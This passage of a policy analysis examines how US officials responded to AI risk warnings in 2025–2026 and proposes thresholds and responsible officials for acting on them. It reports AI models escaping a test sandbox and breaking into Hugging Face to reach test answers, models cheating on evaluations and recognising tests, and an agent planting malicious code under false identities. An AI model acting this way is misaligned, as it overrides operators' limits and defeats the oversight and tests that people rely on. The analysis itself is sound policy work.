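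| Espionage disclosure, November 2025 | Theft of secrets | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Largely automated intrusion | September 2025 | A real campaign | Better defences | Letters from a House committee, 13 days; hearing, 34 days |
| Mythos disclosure, April 2026 | Attacks on critical software | None | Finding and using unknown flaws | Soon | Thousands of flaws in real software | Fix the flaws first | Meeting with bank chiefs, same day; executive order, 56 days |
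| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | AI acting against its operators' wishes | OpenAI's models | Escape from a test, then a break-in | July 2026 | A real breach | None from the companies | A bill in the House, within 7 weeks |

Actions that followed a warning were not necessarily caused by it. The White House, for example, had begun talks with AI companies before the experts published their statement in 2023.

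None of the seven warnings is a tactical warning of a future event. In November 2025 Anthropic could name the attacker because the campaign had already happened. Its Mythos disclosure in April 2026 described in great detail what the model could do, but not who would misuse it, against whom or when, so it was a strategic warning with unusually good evidence. The AI cases are therefore a poor test of Dahl's claim that governments need precise intelligence about a plot. They are relevant to the related question of whether officials act faster once somebody has shown them that a danger is real.

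### The general warnings

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That July, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks.

The US intelligence agencies issue their general warnings in a yearly threat assessment. The law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to present it to Congress, so it appears whether or not anything urgent has happened (ODNI, 2026). Coats warned of a pandemic in the 2019 assessment.

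The agencies gave AI far more space in the edition of 18 March 2026 than in the previous two years, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). They called it a "defining technology for the 21st century", named China as the most capable competitor, and noted that AI had already influenced the choice of targets in recent wars. They also warned that autonomous systems need careful human engineering before armed forces deploy them widely. At the Senate hearing that day, Tulsi Gabbard, the director, gave the example of criminals who had used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort money from governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions.

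Mostly, though, the agencies treated AI as something that shapes the threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists. This is probably accurate, but it leaves no official clearly responsible for AI, since each can see it as part of somebody else's problem.

In 2024 the heads of several agencies spoke at length about AI in election interference and propaganda. Defense One points out that neither the 2026 assessment nor the hearing dealt with the subject in any meaningful way, after two years in which the administration and its party had dismantled programmes against misinformation. The article does not establish why the agencies dropped it, but a yearly survey of all threats makes it easy to omit an unwelcome one, because nobody has to argue that the threat has gone away.

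No US measure on AI clearly followed from the assessment. Anthropic disclosed its findings about Mythos 20 days later, and officials turned to those.

NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), dated 22 June, was more urgent. It was signed by the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, a close intelligence-sharing partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They predicted that the most advanced AI models would exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They named no event, attacker, company or model, and gave no probability.

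In the agencies' warning, "months" refers to the arrival of more capable models, not to an attack, so a winter without an attack would not prove the agencies wrong. But a company director who remembers only the word "months" may well consider the warning a false alarm by the following summer.

The agencies made up for some of this by asking for specific measures. They told company leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed, install security updates faster, deal with software that its makers no longer support, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse their response to a breach. They admitted that none of these measures were new. Most resemble the fences in the fuel example, so a warning without a date can justify them. Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) made the same appeal to organisations in Canada.

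President Trump had already signed an executive order on the subject on 2 June, so the statement cannot have prompted the main US measures. Two signatories led work at US agencies that had been given tasks under the order. The statement looks more like a result of the official response than a cause of it.

### Three demonstrations

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to spy on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reported that the tool had automated 80–90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The company had detected the operation in mid-September, about two months before it told the public.

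On 26 November 2025, leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee wrote to Anthropic, Google and the security firm Quantum Xchange (*Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). They asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify at a hearing on 17 December. No Anthropic executive had yet appeared before Congress about the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). The committee's letter to Anthropic (2025) shows that the hearing was also to cover quantum computing and cloud services, so even this very specific disclosure was one of three topics.

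The Mythos disclosure of 7 April 2026 concerned an AI model's ability to find software flaws, not an attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in a system known for its security. The model had found nearly all the flaws without human guidance. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to a group of large technology and finance companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

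A company that warns of its own product's power has a commercial motive, and some experts suspected a marketing ploy. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and frequent critic of Anthropic, wondered whether the warning was part of the company's "Chicken Little routine". He concluded that it was mostly real, because a model that gets better at programming should also get better at finding mistakes in programs. Boak and O'Brien (2026) report his remarks in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*. They also report that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and called it a "step up" over earlier models, which were already improving quickly.

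Outsiders could also check some of the evidence. Software maintainers had confirmed and fixed the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of each finding, which would let it prove later that it had known of the flaw in April but would not help anyone exploit the flaw in the meantime.

Anthropic was vaguer about timing. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was concerned that large AI-driven attacks would become more likely that year. Co-founder Jack Clark expected other companies to have similar models within a few months, and Chinese developers to release downloadable ones 12 to 18 months later.

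On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It said it had gone to the police but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agent was its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two models, one unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. Without any person ordering it, the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they had worked out that the test answers were there. They reached some internal data and passwords but did little damage. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that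 OpenAI seems not to have noticed the breach for about a week, until Hugging Face published its account.

Researchers had already found that AI models tended to cheat in tests. METR, a group that tests AI models, had reported that cheating was involved in at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks. The AI Security Institute had found in July that every leading model it tested cheated or tried to. These findings were a general warning, not a specific event like a break-in at a named company.

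Someone has to turn an incident into a warning by saying what should be done about it. CNAS did so on 27 July, when its researchers asked for more work on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, government checks on models that companies use only internally, compulsory incident reports, and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main body of experts on advanced AI.

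### What the US government did after April

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury on the day of the Mythos announcement. The two officials wanted to be sure that the banks knew about Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems, according to a source in *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, 2026). Most of the executives were already in Washington for other meetings, which made the warning easy to deliver.

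The delay of zero days in the table is misleading, however, because Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials before it became public, and some of the company's partners had been using it for weeks. The officials who called in the banks had therefore already received a private warning.

On 17 April Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei, and Bessent joined them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to a Trump adviser, the matter had gone up to Wiles so that she could hear Amodei out and decide which of the claims to believe. Besides protection, the administration wanted wider access to Mythos for itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

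In May, technology executives had already gathered at the White House for a signing ceremony when the administration withdrew an executive order on AI, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). The president was worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed a similar order on 2 June, less than two weeks after the postponement.

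*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House order, mentions neither Anthropic nor Mythos. It refers only to "new national security considerations" that come with advanced AI. Lawyers and other outside observers have linked the order to the April disclosure, which is plausible because nearly every task in it concerns computer security.

Within 30 days, agencies were to strengthen the defences of government systems and help institutions such as rural hospitals and community banks get protective tools. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate their repair. Within 60 days, by 1 August, officials were to produce a classified test of models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". They were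 also to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. News reports often described this, not quite accurately, as a review before public release. The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

This is closer to a real threshold than anything US agencies had for hijackings in 2001, because someone has to decide in advance which results matter. But the order specifies only which models the government will ask to see, not what officials should do if a model is too dangerous to release.

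They had to improvise a response ten days later. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and the public version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It presumably did so because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

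The government cited security. The immediate trigger seems to have been a report from Amazon of a way round the models' safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", roughly the danger that the models would reach the wrong hands. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime. Customers got the models back on 1 July.

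OpenAI was more cautious with its next release. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. By 8 July the administration had approved a general launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these episodes amount to licensing, since a company that has watched a rival lose its main products is unlikely to treat a government request as optional. The center is a progressive think tank critical of the administration, but its description of the incentive is convincing.

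The White House said the testing framework was finished in time for the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, so outsiders cannot judge how much it achieves. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to hand over key documents about it, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

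In July officials described the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, as a broad system for coordinating repairs. By 14 August they had reduced it to a filter that sorts reports of flaws, removes duplicates and passes the rest to an existing platform. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a law firm's briefing, adds that commentators doubted whether the people running that platform could handle the number of reports that AI would generate.

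Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to break-ins by AI agents. It would require companies to be able to shut down their models, and to report any shutdown to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary review with a compulsory one by the NSA.

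Moran introduced his AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make companies disclose serious incidents, on 25 June. That was three weeks before anyone outside the two companies knew of the Hugging Face breach, so the bill was not a response to it. None of these bills had become law by early September, and any that Congress does not pass by the end of its term in January 2027 will lapse.

### Whether demonstrated warnings brought faster action

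The Mythos disclosure is the best evidence that warnings about AI led officials to act. President Trump had opposed federal oversight of AI and had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day in office. Eight weeks after the disclosure, he signed an order creating a federal review of new models, and officials stopped and delayed releases within the same month. Neither the threat assessment nor the Five Eyes statement led to a comparable measure.

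The November espionage disclosure fits this pattern less well. It was more specific than Anthropic's April warning, since it named a type of attacker and described a completed operation with real victims, but the clearest official responses to it were letters and a hearing. The executive order came 201 days after the disclosure. If detail about an attack were the main thing that moves officials, the disclosure should have had more effect than the April warning.

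The 2023 extinction statement gave no actor, method, date or demonstration, yet action followed it about as quickly as in 2026. Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House 52 days after the statement, including a commitment to test models before release. The 2026 order, which also included a voluntary arrangement, took 56 days. Five months after the statement, President Biden signed an order that made some reporting compulsory. Officials in 2023 had seen a demonstration of a different kind, though, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months before the statement and they could try it themselves.

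The warning about Mythos may have had an effect because its recipients could check it. Software companies could look at the flaws in their own products, and JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks whose chiefs Bessent wanted to see, was also an Anthropic partner. The recipients also had an obvious next step. Software companies could repair their products, banks could test their systems, and the Treasury already supervised banks. The Hugging Face breach was just as real, but nobody in Washington had the job of preventing AI systems from acting against their operators' intentions, and no software update would fix that general problem.

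A demonstration may also help a warner whom officials distrust. Meyer found that the most effective warners had usually earned the decision-maker's confidence beforehand, but Anthropic had earned officials' distrust. In February the president had declared that the government would not do business with it again, and the Pentagon had tried to label it a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the military use of its models. Yet its chief executive was in the White House ten days after the disclosure. Sacks could accept an argument about how programming skill leads to hacking skill without trusting Anthropic, and officials could also consult the British test.

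### Other reasons for the speed

The government might have had to respond to the models even without a warning from Anthropic. Clark insisted that Mythos was not a "special model", and by late June officials were already worried enough about OpenAI's next release to ask for a limited launch. If another company had released a similar model first, the order might have come a few months later with much the same contents. On this view the disclosure mainly brought the response forward, though a few months could still be valuable to someone repairing the software of a hospital or power grid.

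Rivalry with China drew the House committee's interest to the November disclosure, and the committee's announcement put the Chinese operation in its title. The rivalry also gave officials a reason to want Mythos for American use. But the fear of losing ground to China delayed the May signing. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the risk consultancy Stratfor, warned that limits on new models could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors sell their own. Officials who believe delay is dangerous will set a higher threshold for any measure that causes it.

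The June export controls are the hardest step to explain. The government may have been reacting to a real weakness in the safeguards, or partly continuing its quarrel with Anthropic. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. Without published criteria, it is impossible to tell, so the episode is weak evidence that a demonstration prompted the government to act on the danger.

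Earlier general warnings had also helped governments prepare in some ways. Britain founded its AI Security Institute, under a slightly different name, in 2023, the year of the statement on extinction, so an expert public body could test Mythos within days of the announcement. CAISI's origins also date to 2023. US officials had a precedent for the government examining powerful models. PPC Land, a marketing-news site, observed that the order of June 2026 closely resembles the compulsory review that the president had abolished in January 2025.

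If the 2023 requirements had still been in force in April 2026, the government would probably have had a right to information about Mythos. Instead, it depended on the company's willingness to share it. This supports the argument that strategic warning makes later warnings more useful, but it also shows how easily preparations made after such a warning can disappear.

Three demonstrated warnings are too few to establish a pattern. Anthropic issued two of them, and most of the evidence for speed comes from the Mythos disclosure. Five of the seven warnings in the table came within nine months of one another, so the measures of summer 2026 may have been a response to several at once. The set is also incomplete and skewed towards dramatic cases. According to CNAS, an OpenAI employee told Time that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". Companies face more pressure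 to disclose an incident when it has harmed somebody else. Outsiders also don't know how many demonstrations officials ignored or never heard about.

### Action on hacking and action on the wider danger

Most of the action after April concerned the danger that Anthropic had demonstrated. By 2 June its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was extending access to about 150 more organisations. This work is preparedness in the ordinary sense, although a flaw still has to be repaired after it is found, and the figure does not show how many attacks the work will prevent.

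The government's measures are almost as narrow. The classified benchmark assesses hacking ability, and so does the August framework, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order does not require officials to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the danger Amodei described in 2023, or whether it would deceive its operators. British planners made a similar mistake when they turned a general warning of a pandemic into a plan for influenza. The American mistake is less serious in one respect, because hacking skill also let OpenAI's models leave their test environment, so testing for it is somewhat relevant to loss of control.

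The Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in the order. One of the models involved was for internal use only, but the order's review applies when a developer is preparing to share a model with others. CNAS asked the White House to extend the review to internal models. It also compared CAISI's budget of roughly $10 million a year with about $88 million for the British institute, and cited independent proposals of $59 million to $100 million. The bills by Lieu, Moran and Warner would cover more of the wider danger, but none has become law.

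Internationally, the United States argued for restraint in regulating AI. On 28 August Andrew Bailey, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20. He warned that advanced AI could make cyberattacks faster, larger and cheaper, and called for coordinated steps on the release of new models. Four days later, G20 technology ministers met in North Carolina. At Washington's urging, they unanimously endorsed principles under which governments should make new rules only for problems that existing laws cannot handle. These events show that one part of a government can be alarmed about hacking while the government's general policy is to regulate AI lightly. The technology ministers were not replying directly to Bailey, because their job is different from that of the finance ministers he wrote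 to.

Even within cyber security, the US measures leave out part of what Anthropic warned about. Clark had predicted that Chinese developers would release open, downloadable models with Mythos's abilities, probably during 2027. The August framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Even if it did, a voluntary arrangement with American companies could not bind a Chinese developer. The repairs that Anthropic's partners are making protect their software against a capable model from any country, but only if the partners finish them before such models become common.

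## Turning a general warning about AI into decisions

Intelligence officers developed most of their methods to counter enemies who plan attacks in secret. Some dangers from AI fit that pattern, because a terrorist or a foreign government could use a model as a weapon. Others involve no enemy. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had ordered the break-in or wished the company harm.

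With AI accidents, as with pandemics, analysts don't have to judge an enemy's intentions or worry about provoking it. But they also lose some of their best evidence because there is no plot to penetrate or informant to recruit, so the precise intelligence that Dahl considers necessary may never exist.

Davis wanted analysts to check whether an adversary was manipulating their information. That check is still useful for AI, because a model can distort a test without any human adversary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A reassuring result may therefore mean only that the model recognised the test.

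A more helpful difference is that people can test an AI system before it harms anyone. No intelligence service could have run the attack on Pearl Harbor ten times beforehand to see how often it succeeded, but AI testers can do something close to that. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collected results from a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. A leading model from November 2025 completed 11 steps on average, and one from February 2026 completed 16. Two models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, averaged about 22 and were the first on the list to finish the whole attack, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6. Anyone following the averages could have seen the danger growing for months before Anthropic's announcement.

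A warning based on such tests is still strategic, but it gives some idea of timing. According to CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), once a leading model has a capability, cheaper, foreign or freely downloadable models reliably acquire it soon afterwards. A test of today's best model is therefore a rough forecast of the capabilities many more people will soon have.

People who warn about AI often sell it, whereas the CIA had no commercial interest in the Soviet missiles it counted. According to The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), many people long dismissed the most extreme warnings as hysteria or calculated hype. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial intelligence is facing a crisis of control* quotes an essay in which Amodei wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". An official may fairly ask what Amodei's company gains from such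 a warning.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about risks. CNAS describes the criticism Anthropic received after disclosing that one of its models, in tests, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Other companies' models did the same in similar tests, but Anthropic had made its own model look riskier by disclosing the behavior first. Another developer's lawyers reportedly advised it not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability. Officials who discount every alarming claim from a company will correct for exaggeration but not for companies' reluctance to disclose risks.

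Governments would do better to employ their own testers, but they struggle to hire them. The best-paid AI evaluation post in the 2025 budget request of CAISI's parent agency paid $164,000. OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a similar role.

Finally, the details that would convince an official may also help someone misuse the technology. Intelligence services usually withhold details to protect their sources, but with biological weapons there is another reason to withhold them, because a full public account of how a model helped a novice could help the next novice. Meyer's advice to make warnings specific is therefore hard to follow in public warnings about biological weapons, the danger for which officials might most want proof.

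### Agreeing beforehand who will act

Davis's remedy for unheeded warnings was to make strategic warning a job for the whole government, with policy officials involved from the choice of topic onward. Davis suggested that analysts begin by asking officials which developments worry them most. The topics should generally be the dangers that would do the most damage rather than the most likely ones. Once officials trusted the process, analysts could propose more of the topics themselves.

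When a danger later crossed a threshold, the officials would be responding to a limit they had helped to set. Davis's rough model was Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials help to write the assessments and are supposed to keep that work separate from their policy role. He admitted that he might be romanticising the committee, and he expected his scheme to reduce the number of inconvenient warnings but not eliminate them.

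His method for questioning assumptions also works well for AI. In his example, analysts believe that a friendly government is safe as long as its security forces are loyal. They ask what else could decide its fate, what might trigger a crisis and which signs would appear first, such as a rise in the price of rice that angers the families of junior officers. Officials today might assume that biological attacks will remain rare because few people have the laboratory skills. A joint group would ask what happens if a model can coach an untrained person, whether the release of a downloadable model could suddenly make this possible, and how the government would find out.

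AI companies would have to take part, because they know their models best. Davis worried that policymakers might dominate the analysts. A company could also steer the group away from dangers that are expensive for it to prevent. It would be safer to let companies supply evidence and comment on it, but have the government choose the topics and thresholds.

In an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, Wirtz lists four actions that would connect warning to response. The most practical is to agree in advance who will receive a warning, who will recognise it as one and who will act. Before Pearl Harbor, officials in Washington and Hawaii all received assessments, but each seemed to think somebody else understood the whole situation and would respond.

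Wirtz also wants plans to fit the warning that analysts can provide. A plan that needs months of notice will fail if they can give only days. The US executive order of June 2026 provides up to 30 days of early access. That is long enough to prepare restrictions on a model's use but far too short to build a network for detecting new diseases, so work on the network has to start when officials have only a general warning.

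His other two actions concern expectations and trust. Officials should understand that analysts can rarely predict a specific event and will more often report that an opponent is moving from its routine posture to one from which it could attack. The equivalent for AI is a report that a model has gained a dangerous ability, and officials who wait to see how someone uses it will probably act too late. Trust depends on analysts explaining the limits of what they know and officials explaining what they are trying to achieve. AI companies are also part of this relationship, and in 2026 the US government was in open conflict with one of the most important of them.

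Davis and Wirtz drew these proposals from long experience and past failures, and neither tested them by experiment. But the proposals address the main weakness of the domestic response in the summer of 2001.

### A worked example: biological help for novices

One general warning is that AI may help novices cause biological harm. AI developers and government testing institutes now consider a major terrorist attack of this kind a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

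The evidence of growing AI capability is fairly good. CNAS reports that in 2023 a leading model outperformed 43% of experts on a test of solving virology laboratory problems, and by 2025 another model outperformed 94%. That year several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that it is still hard to tell how much material barriers hold novices back.

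To turn the warning into a possible decision, a government could fill in five entries beforehand. The ones below are invented.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How much better untrained people do at harmless laboratory tasks with the newest model than with ordinary web searches |
| Threshold | Government testers cannot rule out that the model doubles the success rate |
| Responsible official | The national biosecurity director, who has 14 days to decide, or a named deputy |
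| Prepared measure | An order, already drafted, that limits detailed biology help to verified institutions |
| Review date | Six months later, when the order lapses unless the director renews it |

The comparison with web searches matters because a model that only repeats what novices can already find adds little danger. The testers also have to set the size of the trial in advance. In a very small trial they could hardly ever rule out a doubling, so almost every model would cross the threshold. For example, Anterola and colleagues calculate that the two successes in ten attempts in the network test described above are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

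The cost-loss rule can show whether the order is worthwhile. Suppose a serious attack would cause a loss of 100,000, the order would prevent a fifth of that loss, and six months of restrictions would cost 50 in delayed research. If experts put the chance of an attack in those six months at 0.1%, the order saves 20 on average, which is less than it costs. If the trial leads them to raise their estimate to 0.4%, the order saves 80 on average, and the director should sign it.

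Some measures should not wait for the trial. Suppose that screening orders for synthetic DNA costs 15 over the same period and also prevents a fifth of the loss. Screening would be worth the cost at 0.1%, so the general warning is enough to justify it. A group of experts who met in London in April 2026 recommended that countries coordinate such screening, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026).

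The weakest step is estimating the probability of an attack from a trial result. Anterola and colleagues attempted something similar with real data. They multiplied the number of attacks expected in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success does, then adjusted for how widely the developer releases the model. This gave them rough figures for cyberattacks, though many of the inputs were their own assumptions, but they found the evidence too thin to support a figure for biology. The government should therefore present the doubling in the table as a provisional judgement.

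Suppose the testers finish their trial on 3 March and cannot rule out a doubling. They deliver the result to the director in person, and she confirms that she understands it as a warning. She then has until 17 March to sign the order or record her reasons for refusing. She may have a good reason, for example that the company has already added safeguards that worked in a second trial. But she cannot assume that another department is dealing with the warning.

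*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends setting thresholds in advance and linking them to proportionate steps, including tiered access, closer monitoring and limits on releasing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. A government should therefore require less evidence to delay the release of weights than to restrict a service that the developer can change or switch off the next day.

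In September the director has to review the order. If a larger trial finds that the model gives novices little help, she can let the order lapse. It will have cost 50 and ended on time, though critics will call it a false alarm. If a foreign developer has meanwhile released a downloadable model that gives the same help, the order no longer achieves much, and she should spend the effort on screening and disease detection. Without a fixed date, this review might never happen. The US government's 2016 response plan for major cyber incidents went eight years without a substantive revision, according to CNAS.

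### What the current proposals leave blank

Jen Easterly led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025 and had earlier worked in counterterrorism. In an opinion article reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), she compared that summer's AI incidents with the reports of 2001. Besides the Hugging Face breach, she cited an Anthropic agent that had tried to plant malicious code in publicly shared software, using false identities to trick someone into running it.

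Easterly proposed an AI risks council that would meet every week. Company experts and senior intelligence and security officials would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what the government should do now if it were true. Their classified assessment would go to a single White House official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly's former agency had already brought competing companies together to share information about cyber threats, but that group had no regular schedule, and nobody had to act on its findings.

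The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. Their estimates of when AI might match human abilities across most work ranged from this decade to 20 years away, and some thought the idea too vague to plan around. The federation, a research group in Washington, looked for steps that would be useful whoever turned out to be right.

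It proposed that agencies define "signposts", such as AI that can automate a large part of research or work independently for long periods. It also listed "no-regrets" actions, including war games, contingency plans and better government testing. The term is slightly inaccurate, because war games take up officials' time and a testing institute needs a budget. But these demands are small compared with the possible losses, so even a low probability of harm would justify the actions.

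CNAS proposed a more detailed plan, in which the White House's science office and the National Security Council would jointly lead a working group on AI and national security, drawing on CAISI's tests. The group would write "policy playbooks" that set out which legal powers the government could use against each danger and who should be told about it. It would also report to Congress every quarter.

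CNAS rightly criticised the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which improves the flow of information but provides no mechanism for changing policy quickly when a model crosses a critical threshold. Such a mechanism could resemble CISA's existing power to order civilian federal agencies to act. In 2024, after a company disclosed a serious flaw in its remote-access software, CISA ordered them to disconnect the product within two days.

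| Proposal | Indicator | Threshold | Responsible official | Prepared measure | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly's council | Incidents, near misses, new capabilities | None | One senior White House official | Powers to order tests or an emergency response | Weekly |
| Federation of American Scientists | Signposts, in outline | For agencies to define | Mostly "relevant agencies" | Plans and war games, not tied to a signpost | None |
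| CNAS | CAISI's tests | None | Two offices jointly | Playbooks for the group to write | Quarterly |
| Company frameworks | Mostly the company's own tests | Usually, in words | The company | Stronger safeguards, sometimes a halt | Varies |

Easterly is clearest about who must act, but does not say what result should force a decision. Without a threshold, a council that meets every week could easily discuss worrying signs for a year without making a decision. The federation says little about what the response should be or who should be responsible for it. CNAS leaves the response for its working group to write, and its two joint leaders could each wait for the other to act. The best approach would probably combine Easterly's single official, CNAS's proposed playbooks and a few thresholds agreed in advance.

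Companies have filled in more of the entries than governments have. METR compared twelve companies' safety policies in 2025, and Anterola and colleagues summarise the results. Nine included thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting a model's release, and eight gave conditions for halting its development. But the person who decides whether to halt works for the company, which loses money if the model stays unreleased.

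The thresholds are also hard to compare. OpenAI's second-highest level for hacking depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model would cause. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, makes companies publish their frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But it penalises a company only for breaking its own framework, so the company still chooses how to respond. The federal order of June 2026 doesn't specify a response either.

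### Objections to fixed thresholds

A company can change a threshold it set for itself. Anthropic's earlier safety policy listed serious hacking ability as a danger but put off setting an exact threshold. Anterola and colleagues found that the company dropped the category in February 2026 without setting one, though it kept testing for the ability. Two months later it announced Mythos and, even without a threshold, withheld the model from the public. A company can evidently act responsibly without a written threshold, but outsiders then can't know beforehand whether it will.

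Companies can also choose tests that make their models look less capable. In the simulated network, models got up to 59% further with the larger computing budget than with the smaller one. A company that tested with a small budget could truthfully report that its model had failed. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum threshold, with the same test, budget and number of attempts for every company. No institution yet has the power to enforce it. Governments will sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold, but they can announce and explain the change before the next test result.

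Even an honestly run test may miss a danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Planners who treat one reassuring result as the upper limit of the danger could repeat Britain's mistake with its estimate of 200 deaths from a new disease.

Better tests would help, but *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concludes that they may not be enough to avoid a catastrophe. Incident reports and protection for employees who speak out could help reveal some of the dangers that tests miss. For dangers that still go undetected, governments need measures that don't depend on spotting the dangerous model, such as hospitals that can cope with an outbreak whatever its cause.

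An early rule may also fit the wrong danger, as Britain's influenza plan did. In biology, a general warning about AI can refer to quite different tools. *Beyond the Binary: A nuanced path for open-weight advanced AI* (2026) contrasts two American reports. The National Academies found that specialised programs for designing proteins and other biological parts could not yet produce a pandemic germ on their own. RAND warned that general chatbots were quickly approaching expert level. A reader of the first report might continue to monitor the danger, while a reader of the second might restrict access at once. The worked example would catch only the kind of help that RAND described.

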